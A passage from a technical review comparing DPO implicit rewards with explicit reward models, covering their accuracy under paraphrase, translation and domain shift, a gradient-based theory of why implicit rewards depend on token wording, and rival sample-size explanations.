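| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | In-distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 | −0.1 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | Token-level | 98.8 | 51.5 | +47.3 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | Domain | 48.7 | 47.5 | +1.2 |
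| RewardMATH | Paraphrased | Domain | 46.7 | 43.3 | +3.4 |
| RewardMATH | French | Domain | 48.4 | 47.5 | +0.9 |
| RewardMATH | Spanish | Domain | 48.5 | 46.2 | +2.3 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 | −13.6 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward is less accurate on average than the explicit reward model under token-level shift (60.2% vs. 66.5%) but more accurate under domain shift (72.0% vs. 62.1%). After training on RewardMATH, the two are nearly level under domain shift, at 51.7% for the implicit reward and 50.5% for the explicit reward model.

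The explicit reward model's lead on familiar and paraphrased chat pairs is very consistent. It won all 18 comparisons on each of those test sets, 16 on the Spanish pairs and 13 on the French ones. (Differences of up to one point counted as ties.)

Razin and colleagues also trained another kind of explicit reward, in which a language model is asked whether a response is correct and the reward is the probability that it answers "Yes". After UltraFeedback training, this version's accuracy was 71.4% in-distribution, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift, much like the ordinary explicit reward model's. After RewardMATH training, its accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs was 91.8%, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward. This version has no added linear layer, so that layer cannot be the only reason explicit rewards are more accurate on these pairs.

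### Does rewording widen the gap?

In the chat experiment, paraphrasing the responses barely changed the explicit reward model's lead over the implicit reward, which went from 10.6 points to 10.8. Translation narrowed the lead.

| Change to the UltraFeedback responses | Explicit loses | Implicit loses |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 6.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Translation into French | 10.7 points | 3.0 points |
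| Translation into Spanish | 9.0 points | 3.4 points |

The implicit reward had less accuracy to lose because it started only 14.6 points above chance, compared with 25.2 for the explicit reward model. Relative to that starting advantage, paraphrasing hurt the implicit reward more. The implicit reward kept 54% of its advantage, while the explicit reward model kept 74%. Translation hurt the explicit reward model more by the same measure, with the implicit reward keeping an average of 78% and the explicit reward model 61%.

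Razin and colleagues argue that the gap appears on the original responses, before any paraphrasing, because held-out chat pairs are already rather like a token-level shift. They resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If ordinary held-out pairs already count as reworded, deliberate rewording should arguably widen the gap further, but measured in points, it did not.

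The maths experiment gives much stronger support. Both kinds of reward scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the explicit reward model rose to 98.8%, while the implicit reward fell to chance. The explicit reward model won all 18 comparisons.

This may not be a pure change of wording, however. The writers may have changed too, and a reward model can rank RewardBench's maths pairs by the two writers' styles alone. The 47-point gap shows that the explicit reward model learned something from RewardMATH that carried over to RewardBench and the implicit reward did not, but it doesn't show that this was an understanding of mathematics.

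### Where the implicit reward does better

Most of the implicit reward's ten-point lead under domain shift comes from the same RewardBench maths pairs. After UltraFeedback training, it leads by 22.4 points on those pairs, which adds about 7.5 points to its average lead across the three test sets. Code adds another 2.5 points and RewardMATH adds none. Without RewardBench's maths pairs, the average lead falls to 3.8 points.

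Results differed greatly between the two maths test sets, although both appear to test the same ability. Neither kind of reward had been trained specifically on maths. On RewardMATH, each won seven comparisons and four were tied, while on RewardBench's maths pairs the implicit reward won 14 of 18. If the implicit reward were better at recognising correct maths after chat training, we would expect it to have some advantage on both.

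The explicit reward model's score on RewardBench maths also varied widely across seeds. Its standard deviation was 4.1 points, the largest in the experiment and about five times that of the implicit reward. An average of 51.3% could mean either that the models had no preference between the two writers' styles, or that some favoured one style and some the other, and the two groups cancelled out.

Code is better evidence for the implicit reward, which led there after both kinds of training. It won 13 of 18 comparisons after UltraFeedback, with five ties, and 16 of 18 after RewardMATH. This time both kinds of reward had the same backbones and training data. The result fits the suggestion that a score added up token by token is good at detecting small errors.

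The reason for the advantage is unclear. The explicit reward model separated the two programs by a slightly wider margin than the implicit reward did, relative to the overall spread of each one's scores, so its scores did respond to small changes. The code pairs differ from chat pairs both in subject and in how similar the two responses are. Testing code pairs with entirely different programs would show which difference matters.

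In the other domain-shift tests after maths training, on UltraFeedback and its three variants, both kinds of reward scored between 43% and 49%. Neither had evidently learned to rank chat responses from 1,000 maths pairs, so the small differences in accuracy there are weak evidence about either one. These similar scores keep the overall domain-shift averages close, even though the implicit reward leads by 13.6 points on code.

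### How much could the choice of test pairs matter?

A test set of 200 pairs leaves room for error. If a reward model's true accuracy is p, its score on n randomly chosen pairs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With n = 200, the standard error is 3.1 points at 75% accuracy and 3.5 points at 50%. The standard deviations that Razin and colleagues report are mostly below 1.5 points, but they measure only variation between seeds. All the seeds use the same test pairs, so if those pairs happen to be unusually easy for one kind of reward, running more seeds will repeat the advantage.

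The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two rewards depends on how often they disagree. If exactly one of them is right on 30% of the 200 pairs, and the difference in accuracy is small, the standard error is about √(0.30/200), or 3.9 points. Averaging over six language models reduces this somewhat if they make mistakes on different pairs, but not if they all make mistakes on the same ones.

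By this standard, the explicit reward model's leads of 2.9 points on French and 5.0 on Spanish could be due to chance, as could at least part of the apparent narrowing of the gap under translation. The 7.6-point difference on code after UltraFeedback training is about two standard errors, and the 13.6-point difference after maths training is less likely to be chance. The leads of over ten points on original and paraphrased chat pairs are also unlikely to be chance. However, the four UltraFeedback test sets are versions of the same 200 pairs, so their results are not independent.

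### Why do these results differ from the earlier study?

Lin and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback but found a much smaller gap on held-out pairs. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Razin and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback training pairs | 2,000 | Full set, at least 100,000 |
| Passes, implicit / explicit | 5 / 5 | 2 / 1 |
| β | 0.01 | 0.03 |
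| Learning rate, implicit / explicit | 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ / 5×10⁻⁶ |
| Base models | Six, 1B to 8B | Three, 2B to 7B |
| In-distribution accuracy, implicit / explicit | 64.6 / 75.2 | 78.8 / 80.5 |

The studies differ mostly in how well the implicit reward did. Even with Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues' smallest model, it reached 74.8%, ten points above its average in the later study. The explicit reward model reached 77.5% with Gemma-2B, only about two points above its later average. The comparison is rough because the base models and test pairs differed, but it suggests that a small part of UltraFeedback was enough for the explicit reward model to do fairly well, but not for the implicit reward.

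Too little training data is therefore a plausible cause of the larger gap. This would fit Shi and colleagues' finding that the explicit reward model was more accurate when pairs were scarce. It would also fit the Arena result, where the implicit reward was slightly more accurate in-distribution after training on 22,000 pairs. If data size is the main cause, the implicit reward's in-distribution disadvantage must mostly disappear somewhere between 2,000 and 22,000 pairs, at least for data like these.

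The number of passes over the training data could matter too. To make the comparison fair, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward until they ranked more than 99.3% of the training pairs correctly. Preference labels contain disagreements and mistakes, so a model that fits nearly all of them has probably memorised some. Zhang and colleagues found that the implicit reward can memorise random labels more easily than the explicit reward model, so the two may not learn equally useful rules even when their training accuracy is equal.

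Extra passes over the data did much less harm when data were plentiful. In Lin and colleagues' tuning runs for Gemma-7B, the implicit reward's accuracy was 79.2% to 80.5% with two passes over UltraFeedback and 78.7% to 80.4% with three. Five passes over 2,000 pairs could still be harmful, because the model sees the same few examples repeatedly.

Because β was small, DPO had to change the language model a lot to reach its low training loss. An average loss below 0.04 implies an average reward margin of at least 3.2, so at β = 0.01 the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses must differ by at least 320 on average. At β = 0.03, a difference of 107 would give the same loss. The responses were at most 512 tokens long, so a difference of 320 requires large changes in the probabilities of many tokens.

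Even so, β is probably not the main reason for the conflict. Razin and colleagues repeated the chat experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with lower and higher values of β, and separately with other learning rates, and found the same pattern each time. They did not vary the amount of training data or the number of passes over it. One could test the data explanation directly by training both kinds of reward on, say, 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and evaluating them all on the same test pairs.

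### The conflict over prompt shift and reasoning

The two studies also seem to disagree about unfamiliar subjects. Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward model did better when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. Razin and colleagues found no such advantage when the subject changed from chat to maths or code.

These results can both be right, because moving from Reddit posts to news articles is a smaller change than moving from chat to code. The task is still summarisation, and similar qualities make a summary good in both cases. Most of the unfamiliar datasets in the earlier study contained chat or answers to general questions, which are also more alike than chat and code. The explicit reward model might do better when the new pairs differ in wording but call for the same sort of judgement, and lose that advantage when they call for a different sort.

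No one has tested this explanation. Razin and colleagues assigned each test set to a category in advance, but by subject rather than by measured similarity. That makes it easy to call a dataset "reworded" if the explicit reward model ranks its responses more accurately and "a new domain" if it doesn't.

The two studies conflict more directly on RewardBench, where both tested on the maths and code pairs after training on UltraFeedback. With maths and code weighted equally, as in RewardBench, the implicit reward averages 78.4% in the later study, 15 points above the explicit reward model's 63.4%. Lin and colleagues had reported 71.7% for the implicit reward with Gemma-2B, 11 points below the explicit reward model's 83.0%.

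This time the explicit reward model's score changes most, and is nearly 20 points lower in the later study. Data size might explain this as well. The full UltraFeedback set may include enough technical questions to teach an explicit reward model something about maths and code. A random sample of 2,000 would contain far fewer.

The two studies may also have used different subsets of RewardBench, and a preference for one style of maths solution could change with the base model or the sample of training data. So neither study establishes which kind of reward ranks reasoning responses more accurately after training on chat.

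### Do public models show the same sensitivity to wording?

If implicit rewards depend more on exact wording, released DPO models might lose more accuracy than explicit reward models on rewritten benchmarks. Studies of dialect, translation and small text edits let us check this, although the models they compare differ in much more than reward type.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on a version of RewardBench in African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. After removing items that contained code, they converted the remaining 1,843 pairs using rules that change grammar and spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Speakers of the dialect had helped validate the rules in earlier work.

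All 17 models became less accurate. The study does not compare reward types, but it reports each model's type, so we can average the results by type. The five DPO models lost 3.8 points on average, and the 12 explicit reward models lost 4.0. The loss was statistically significant for a similar proportion of each type, three of the DPO models and nine of the explicit ones.

Both kinds of reward model made potentially harmful mistakes. The DPO model Matter-0.1-7B-boost-DPO-preview scored a refusal above a response that revealed a PIN when the question was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking when the question was in dialect. An explicit reward model, internlm2-20b-reward, went from favouring a cautious answer about blood test results to favouring one that offered to interpret them.

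The two kinds of reward did differ when Mire and colleagues compared the score of each RewardBench response in mainstream English with the score of its dialect version. Every model tended to score the mainstream version higher, but the difference averaged 0.52 standard deviations for DPO models and 0.75 for explicit reward models. On social media posts and transcribed speech originally in the dialect, four of the five DPO models scored the dialect version higher on average, while the explicit reward models were split.

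Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities may explain this, because it removes much of the advantage that mainstream English gets from being more common in training text. This is only a guess, because the models also had different training data, and the human-written texts had no prompts. The DPO models were also no better at ranking two responses in the dialect, despite their weaker preference for mainstream wording.

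Translation gives a similar result for accuracy. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench's prompts and responses into 23 languages. Explicit reward models and DPO models both lost more than 8% accuracy on average, and the worst model of each kind lost more than 13%. Language models that compared the two responses in writing lost only 3%.

When the language changes, the underlying language model may matter more than the type of reward. Tülu 2 13B DPO, the only DPO model in the study's top ten, scored 73.6% in German but 57.5% in Persian. The explicit reward model BTRM Qwen 2 7B showed a similar gap, scoring 75.5% in Portuguese but 60.5% in Greek. A reward model can hardly judge a response well if its underlying language model has seen little text in that language.

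Averages over a whole benchmark can also hide large differences between categories. In Gureja and colleagues' results, translation lowered Tülu 2 13B DPO's score by 20.4 points on Chat but raised it slightly on Reasoning. The explicit reward model URM Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8 points on Chat and 6.6 on Reasoning. One pair of models is not enough to attribute the difference on Reasoning to the type of reward.

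Zang and colleagues' study of perturbed inputs includes only two DPO models, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and the much steadier tulu-2-dpo-13b. SOLAR's confidence also fell significantly when words in the responses were replaced with synonyms or the responses were translated into another language. Of the 21 explicit reward models, 17 had a significant drop in confidence with synonyms and 18 with translation. SOLAR therefore behaved like most explicit reward models, while tulu-2-dpo-13b was closer to the few without a significant drop.

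None of these studies shows DPO models losing more accuracy or confidence than explicit reward models when the wording changes. This is mostly consistent with the matched chat experiment, where both kinds of reward lost almost the same number of points under paraphrasing. It is harder to reconcile with the collapse of the implicit reward after maths training, but the public DPO models were trained on broader data, and the dialect rules left much of the original wording intact. Testing whether such a collapse is common would require applying the same dialect rules and translations to implicit and explicit rewards trained from one model on the same pairs.

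## Why would the implicit reward depend more on wording?

When a reward model trains on one preference pair, its scores for other responses change too. In Razin and colleagues' analysis of these changes, training raises an explicit reward model's scores for responses whose hidden representations resemble the chosen response's, whatever words they use. The implicit reward's changes also depend on which tokens the responses share, so training can lower its score for a response that means the same as the chosen one.

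The proof of a gap covers only one-token responses and a frozen backbone. The experiments suggest that something similar happens in ordinary reward models, though probably more weakly.

### The effect of one training step

Suppose a reward model trains on a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. How does this change its score for another response y′ to a prompt x′?

Gradient descent moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient ∇r(x, y) records how fast the score of y would change with each parameter. For the Bradley–Terry loss and a small learning rate η,

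change in r(x′, y′) ≈ η · g · ⟨∇r(x′, y′), ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)⟩.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The factor g is σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)), which lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The score of y′ therefore rises if the parameter changes that favour y⁺ over y⁻ also favour y′.

This formula holds for both kinds of reward, and only the gradients differ. To simplify the gradients, Razin and colleagues assume that training keeps the backbone fixed and changes only the output layer. The output layer is the weight vector u in an explicit reward model and the unembedding matrix in a DPO model.

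For the explicit reward model, the score is ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩, so its gradient with respect to u is simply h(x, y). The change becomes

η · g · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩.

The score of y′ rises if its hidden representation aligns better with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's. The words of y′ affect the score only through this representation. Hidden representations are known to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response can rise in score even if the two share no words.

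### How tokens enter the implicit reward

The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, by taking the inner product of that token's row with the current hidden representation. It then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so a token can lose probability just because another token's logit has risen.

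The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. The inner product of two such gradients is a double sum that compares every token of y′ with every token of a training response y:

S(y) = Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y) · ⟨h(x′, y′ before token k), h(x, y before token l)⟩.

The implicit reward of y′ then changes by approximately

η · g · β² · (S(y⁺) − S(y⁻)).

The inner products are much like those in the explicit formula, except that they compare partial responses. The coefficient ρ has no counterpart there. If token k of y′ is a and token l of y is b, then

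ρ = 1[a = b] − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap.

Here 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. P(a in b's place) is the probability the model gives to a at the point where b occurs. The overlap is the sum, over all vocabulary tokens, of the product of each token's probabilities in the two places.

When the tokens match, ρ is positive, and the term works as it does in an explicit reward model. ρ can be negative when the tokens differ, particularly if each would fit well in the other's place, as two synonyms would. A negative ρ reverses the effect of similar hidden representations, so the more similar the contexts are, the more the chosen response lowers the new response's implicit reward.

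In a small invented example, a model answers a yes-or-no question in one word and trains on a pair in which "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected. Every answer follows the same prompt, so the inner products are all equal and only ρ matters. The overlap is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.30.

| Answer | Probability before the step | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
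| sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The last column is proportional to the change in each answer's implicit reward. Training on "yes" lowers the implicit reward of "sure", although the two mean the same here. It also lowers the implicit reward of "never" by the same amount, so "sure" and "never" keep their order. Both fall because "yes" started out more likely than "no", so raising "yes" takes more probability from the other words than lowering "no" gives back. If "no" had started out more likely, both would have risen.

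In longer responses, the changes can differ. The chosen and rejected responses begin differently, so a later word in a new response may follow a context that resembles one of them more than the other. Suppose that ρ is −0.4 throughout, and that inner products are 1 for similar contexts and 0.2 for dissimilar ones. A new word then contributes −0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.32 if its context is like the chosen response's, and +0.32 if its context is like the rejected response's. An explicit reward model with the same inner products would change by +0.8 and −0.8 in these two cases, so the implicit reward has learned the opposite ranking.

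The double sum is adapted from *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), an earlier paper led by Razin. It studied a different DPO failure, in which the chosen responses become less likely during training. When DPO was used to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests, probability could move from the preferred refusals to responses with the opposite meaning. This tended to happen when the chosen and rejected responses had similar hidden representations, and filtering out such pairs prevented it. The failure concerns raw probability, not the ranking of pairs, but it shows that training on a response can make one with the opposite meaning more likely.

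### A case where the gap is provable

The double sum shows that the implicit reward can move the wrong way, but not how often it does. For a proof, Razin and colleagues turn to a simpler case. Their Theorem 2 makes three assumptions:

- The hidden representations stay fixed during training.
- Every response in the training set is a single token.
- Some setting of the output layer ranks every training pair correctly, for each kind of reward.

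Both kinds of reward train by gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the reference model is the DPO model's own starting point. The test pairs also have one-token responses, none of which appeared as a response in training. The theorem then has three conclusions:

- Both rewards eventually rank every training pair correctly, and their training loss approaches zero.
- The implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% at every point in training.
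- The explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly at least every test pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly.

The max-margin separator is the shortest weight vector that scores each chosen training response at least 1 higher than its rejected partner. The proof uses the known result about logistic regression that, if some weight vector can rank all the training pairs correctly, gradient descent keeps lengthening the learned weight vector and gradually turns it towards the max-margin separator.

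The implicit reward model's 50% accuracy holds however well the hidden representations encode meaning, but the explicit reward model's guaranteed accuracy depends entirely on those representations. If the max-margin separator ranks no test pair correctly, the guaranteed accuracy is zero, and the explicit reward model could do worse than guessing.

### A four-token example

In a toy example, the vocabulary is "yes", "no", "sure" and "never". The only prompt has one training pair, "yes" preferred over "no", and one test pair, "sure" preferred over "never". The DPO model has a β of 1 and starts by giving each word a probability of 25%.

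A word's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, which is the same for all four words. That term cancels when we subtract the reward of "no" from the reward of "yes". The DPO loss therefore depends only on the logits of those two words, so in the unembedding matrix training changes only their rows and leaves those for "sure" and "never" unchanged. If the logit of "yes" rises by 5 and that of "no" falls by 5, the probabilities of "sure" and "never" both drop to about 0.7%, and their implicit rewards are still equal.

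For the explicit reward model, we invented the hidden representation of each answer below so that its first number roughly tracks agreement. The difference between "yes" and "no" is (2, 0), so training on this pair can move a weight vector u that starts at zero only along the first coordinate. We calculated the scores with u = (5, 0), which gives the training pair a reward margin of 10, as in the DPO model.

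| Answer | Hidden representation | Explicit score | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0.5) | 5 | 1.37 |
| no | (−1, 0.5) | −5 | −8.63 |
| sure | (0.8, −0.3) | 4 | −3.63 |
| never | (−0.6, −0.4) | −3 | −3.63 |

The explicit reward model ranks "sure" above "never", while the implicit reward ties them, which counts as 50% accuracy. One training step would have been enough to produce this result. But if the representation of "sure" had been (−0.8, −0.3), the explicit reward model would have given it a reward of −4 and ranked the pair wrongly.

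The explicit reward model processes the answer before scoring it. Its backbone takes "sure" as input and produces a representation of what the word means in reply to this prompt. The implicit reward depends on how likely "sure" was after the prompt, so in the one-token case the backbone never processes the answer. The DPO model's only information about "sure" comes from that word's row in the unembedding matrix, which is unchanged.

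### What if the responses repeat?

Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, prove that under conditions similar to those of Theorem 2, a DPO-trained model's implicit reward generalises well to new prompts. Their result is compatible with Theorem 2, despite sounding like the opposite, because their test prompts come with the same responses as the training prompts.

In their setting, prompts fall into clusters, which might correspond to personality traits or political views. All prompts in a cluster share one chosen and one rejected response. Training on a pair with prompt x changes the reward margin of a test pair with prompt x′ in proportion to

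s · ⟨h(x′), h(x)⟩,

where s measures how far the two pairs share their preferences. For one-token responses, s gains 1 if the chosen responses match and 1 if the rejected ones match. It loses 1 whenever the chosen response of one pair is the rejected response of the other. After training on "yes" over "no", it takes these values:

| Test pair | s |
|---|---|
| "yes" over "no" | 2 |
| "sure" over "no" | 1 |
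| "sure" over "never" | 0 |
| "no" over "yes" | −2 |

Im and Li's theorem concerns pairs like the one in the top row, with s = 2, where what the model learns from one prompt carries over to any prompt with a similar hidden representation. Theorem 2 concerns pairs with s = 0, where nothing carries over however similar the prompts are. The pair "sure" over "no" lies in between. The DPO model has never trained on "sure", but it has learned to make "no" less likely, which is enough to rank the pair correctly. The implicit reward ranks no better than chance only if both responses are new.

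Im and Li's guarantee is more useful for the trend it predicts than for the size of its bound. In the 2024 version of *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, the simplified bound on the error rate is 2KQ²·exp(−Q^(1/4)/6), for K pairs of clusters with Q training prompts in each cluster. Even with K = 1, this falls below 100% only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion, though an appendix gives a tighter bound. When Im and Li trained all the parameters of Llama 2 on 1 to 16 personas from the Persona dataset, reward margins on new prompts grew more slowly with more personas, as the theory predicts.

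The agreement experiment fits both results, since the implicit reward worked on new prompts but not on new responses. Razin and colleagues consider new responses the more realistic test. They are surely right about whole responses, since a chatbot seldom gives the same long answer twice, but individual tokens recur all the time.

### Why was accuracy near zero and not 50%?

Theorem 2 suggests an accuracy of about 50% on paraphrases, but in the agreement experiment the implicit reward almost always ranked them backwards. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because the responses were several tokens long and not all of those tokens were new. One possible cause of the reversal is the sign of ρ. A final word such as "certainly" would have fitted where "yes" stood in the training responses, so its coefficient with "yes" is probably negative. If "My response would be" leads to a hidden representation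 like that of "A truthful reply is", the agreeing paraphrase loses reward. If "I lean toward" resembles the start of a rejected response, such as "Considering the statement, I say", the disagreeing paraphrase gains reward. Razin and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, but they do not report the coefficients or the similarities between these contexts.

The other is the opening word "My", which the agreeing paraphrases shared with half of the rejected training responses. All responses to a prompt have the same context at the first position, so their hidden representations there are identical. Training directly lowers the logit of "My" at that position, but not the logit of "I", which opened both disagreeing paraphrases and appeared in training only in the middle of a sentence. Since the models trained for 50 passes over 80 prompts, even small changes at each step could add up to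 a large one.

Both explanations follow from the same formula, and both may contribute to the reversal. If negative coefficients between synonyms caused most of it, we should expect such reversals to be common among paraphrases, whereas an effect of "My" would be specific to these sentences.

The explicit reward model's perfect score is easier to connect to the theory. Razin and colleagues took the language models before any reward training, computed the max-margin separator from their hidden representations, and applied it to the paraphrased pairs. The separator ranked every pair correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of pairs for the base models, so the representations needed to recognise agreement in new words existed before reward training.

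### Do other differences between the rewards explain the gap?

Besides differing from the explicit reward in its sensitivity to tokens, the implicit reward uses hidden representations from the middle of the response, which could be misleading because they reflect only part of the response's meaning. It also subtracts a reference model's log-probability.

Razin and colleagues tested both differences by training two further variants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their UltraFeedback pairs:

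| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Explicit, averaged | Linear layer applied to the average of the hidden representations at all positions in the response |
| Implicit, without a reference | Log-probability under the trained model, in training as well as testing |

Each variant behaved much like the standard version of its kind. Both implicit rewards were less robust to changes of wording than both explicit ones, and did as well or better on maths and code. The analysis predicts this, because averaging the hidden representations does not make the explicit score depend on matching tokens. The reference model's log-probability is also constant during training, so it has no gradient and adds no term to the double sum. However, the comparison covers one language model with three seeds, and the results are shown only in bar charts. Razin and colleagues also note that intermediate representations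 might still do harm where the last token can reverse a response's meaning.

The implicit reward from the variant without a reference model stayed strong on maths and code. So at least on those test sets, the reference model does not seem to be the source of the implicit reward's advantage, although *RM-Bench* suggests that it is for DPO models.

The result of the agreement experiment held at learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ (the standard is 10⁻⁶) and at values of β from 0.005 to 0.1, so a poor choice of these settings does not explain the gap either.

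### A verifier that answers "Yes" or "No"

Razin and colleagues also trained a verifier, which makes a more informative comparison. Its reward is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. Like the implicit reward, this reward is based on token probabilities computed with the unembedding matrix. But the verifier takes the response as part of its input, and only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" count.

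Under the frozen-backbone assumption, the change in its score for y′ after training on one pair is approximately

η · P(Yes) · (γ⁺ · ⟨h′, h⁺⟩ + γ⁻ · ⟨h′, h⁻⟩).

Here h′, h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden representations at the end of the question for the new, chosen and rejected responses, and P(Yes) is the current score of y′. The coefficients γ⁺ and γ⁻ depend on the model's predicted answer to each question, not on whether y′ shares any words with the training responses. The coefficient γ⁺ is never negative, so resembling the chosen response cannot lower the score of y′. The coefficient γ⁻ is usually negative, but it can be positive, in which case resembling the rejected response would raise the score of y′.

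In the experiments, the verifier behaved like the ordinary explicit reward model. It ranked all the paraphrases in the agreement experiment correctly, and it was more accurate than the implicit reward on paraphrased chat pairs in all 18 comparisons. On code, the implicit reward was again more accurate, in 12 of 18 comparisons after chat training and 14 after maths training. The implicit reward's weakness on new wording and its strength on code therefore both seem to be linked to scoring a response by the probabilities of its tokens.

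The verifier is an imperfect control because its loss differs from the implicit reward's. It is trained to answer "Yes" for each chosen response and "No" for each rejected one, without comparing the two directly. But the ordinary explicit reward model has the same loss as the implicit reward and gives results similar to the verifier's, so the difference in loss is unlikely to matter much here.

### How far do the assumptions hold?

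The frozen backbone is the most questionable assumption, since DPO normally trains the whole language model. Razin and colleagues justify it by pointing out that some reward models with frozen backbones have done well, but this supports the explicit formula more than the implicit one.

A backbone that can change gives the implicit reward another way to generalise. In the four-token example, training would also move the prompt's hidden representation towards the row for "yes" and away from the row for "no". This would change the margin of "sure" over "never" in proportion to

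⟨row(sure) − row(never), row(yes) − row(no)⟩.

If words with similar meanings have similar rows, this is positive, and "sure" moves ahead. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the backbone adds terms to their formulas, but find them hard to interpret because they depend on the network's architecture. They trained every parameter in their experiments, and infer from the results that these terms do not cancel the effect of tokens.

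That inference is sound for the agreement experiment, where the implicit reward failed almost completely, but only partly sound for real chat data, where it still ranked paraphrased pairs more accurately than chance. Some of what the model learned carried over to new wording, either through the backbone or through tokens the paraphrases shared with the training responses.

The assumption that responses are single, unseen tokens is also unrealistic. A pair of 200-token responses contributes 40,000 terms to the double sum, many involving common words such as "the" that occur in both chosen and rejected responses. Some terms push the score in the right direction and others in the wrong direction, and we cannot tell from the theory which will outweigh the other. Paraphrasing a long answer is therefore a much less extreme case than replacing "yes" with "sure".

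The analysis also does not explain why the implicit reward does better on code. Razin and colleagues say other factors probably affect how both kinds of reward generalise, and they leave open whether there are cases where the implicit reward is consistently better.

### A rival explanation based on sample size

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of data that each kind of reward needs. Wording has no special role in their theory, mainly because they use a different model of how DPO assigns probabilities than Razin and colleagues do. Razin and colleagues give each token its own row of weights, as real language models do. Shi and colleagues describe each token in its context by a list of features, and all tokens at a given position share one set of weights. In that model, training on "yes" over "no" would also raise the reward of "sure" relative to "never" if the words had suitably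 similar features, as it would in an explicit reward model.

No one has yet repeated the agreement experiment with thousands of new prompts but the same eight training responses, which could help distinguish the two theories. Shi and colleagues' theory suggests that the implicit reward would gradually catch up with the explicit reward, whereas Razin and colleagues' theory suggests it would keep failing on the paraphrases because their words would be as unfamiliar as before.

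Shi and colleagues' proof applies more narrowly than its main results might imply. It shows that DPO's error is at least of order d/n only when the number of training pairs, n, is at least about d², where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, that is nearly 17 million pairs, or 46 times as many as in the largest preference dataset in Lin and colleagues' study. The explicit reward model's faster rate of k·log(d)/n also requires a method that searches for the best solution using only k features, which is generally impractical when d is large. For a practical alternative, they prove a bound of order √(k·log(d)/n), but this is larger than d/n when n exceeds d², so the proof does not show that the practical method beats DPO. Razin and colleagues similarly object that the result depends on unusual reward models and an estimation method tailored to the task.

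The advantage also depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model with a frozen backbone used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If the model had 4,096 features and we ignore constant factors, k·log(d) would then be only 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than d.

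## Is the gap due to generating being harder than judging?

A DPO-trained model both writes and scores answers, while an explicit reward model only scores them. Some researchers suspect that this double role makes the implicit reward less accurate. Generating an answer can be harder than judging one, just as solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking a completed one, so a model that has to learn both might judge worse than one that only learns to judge.

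Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones even if the model almost never generates a right one. This refutes the simplest version of the explanation, that a model must be able to generate right answers in order to judge them. The proof doesn't rule out a weaker version, that a score computed from token probabilities takes more data or a larger network to learn than an explicit reward does.

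### Why token probabilities might be harder to learn

The most developed form of the argument comes from Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Like the theory of Shi and colleagues, it rests on the fact that DPO has to spread a response's reward over its tokens. If r(y) is the reward of a complete response y, then the value of writing token a after the partial response s is

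Q(s, a) = log Σ exp r(y),

where the sum runs over every complete response that begins with s and then a. (With a reference model, each term also carries that model's probability for the rest of the response.) The logits of the best policy are these Q values, up to a constant at each position. Getting from r to Q takes planning, while getting from Q to the policy takes only a softmax. Learning token probabilities directly therefore means learning the result of the planning.

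To judge routes through a maze, a model needs to learn that good ones reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route, it needs to know which way to turn at every junction. A few example routes may be enough for it to learn to judge routes but not to produce them.

Swamy and colleagues point out a difficulty with their own argument. Both kinds of reward can use the same network, so there are as many possible generators to search through as possible judges, and textbook learning theory gives no reason for one to need more data. They also prove that RLHF and DPO end with equally good policies if both kinds can express the same reward functions and training is perfect. Their explanation depends on neural networks tending to learn simple functions from fewer examples. They argue that the best judge is often a simpler function than the best generator, so it can be learned from less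 data.

### What the earlier papers compared

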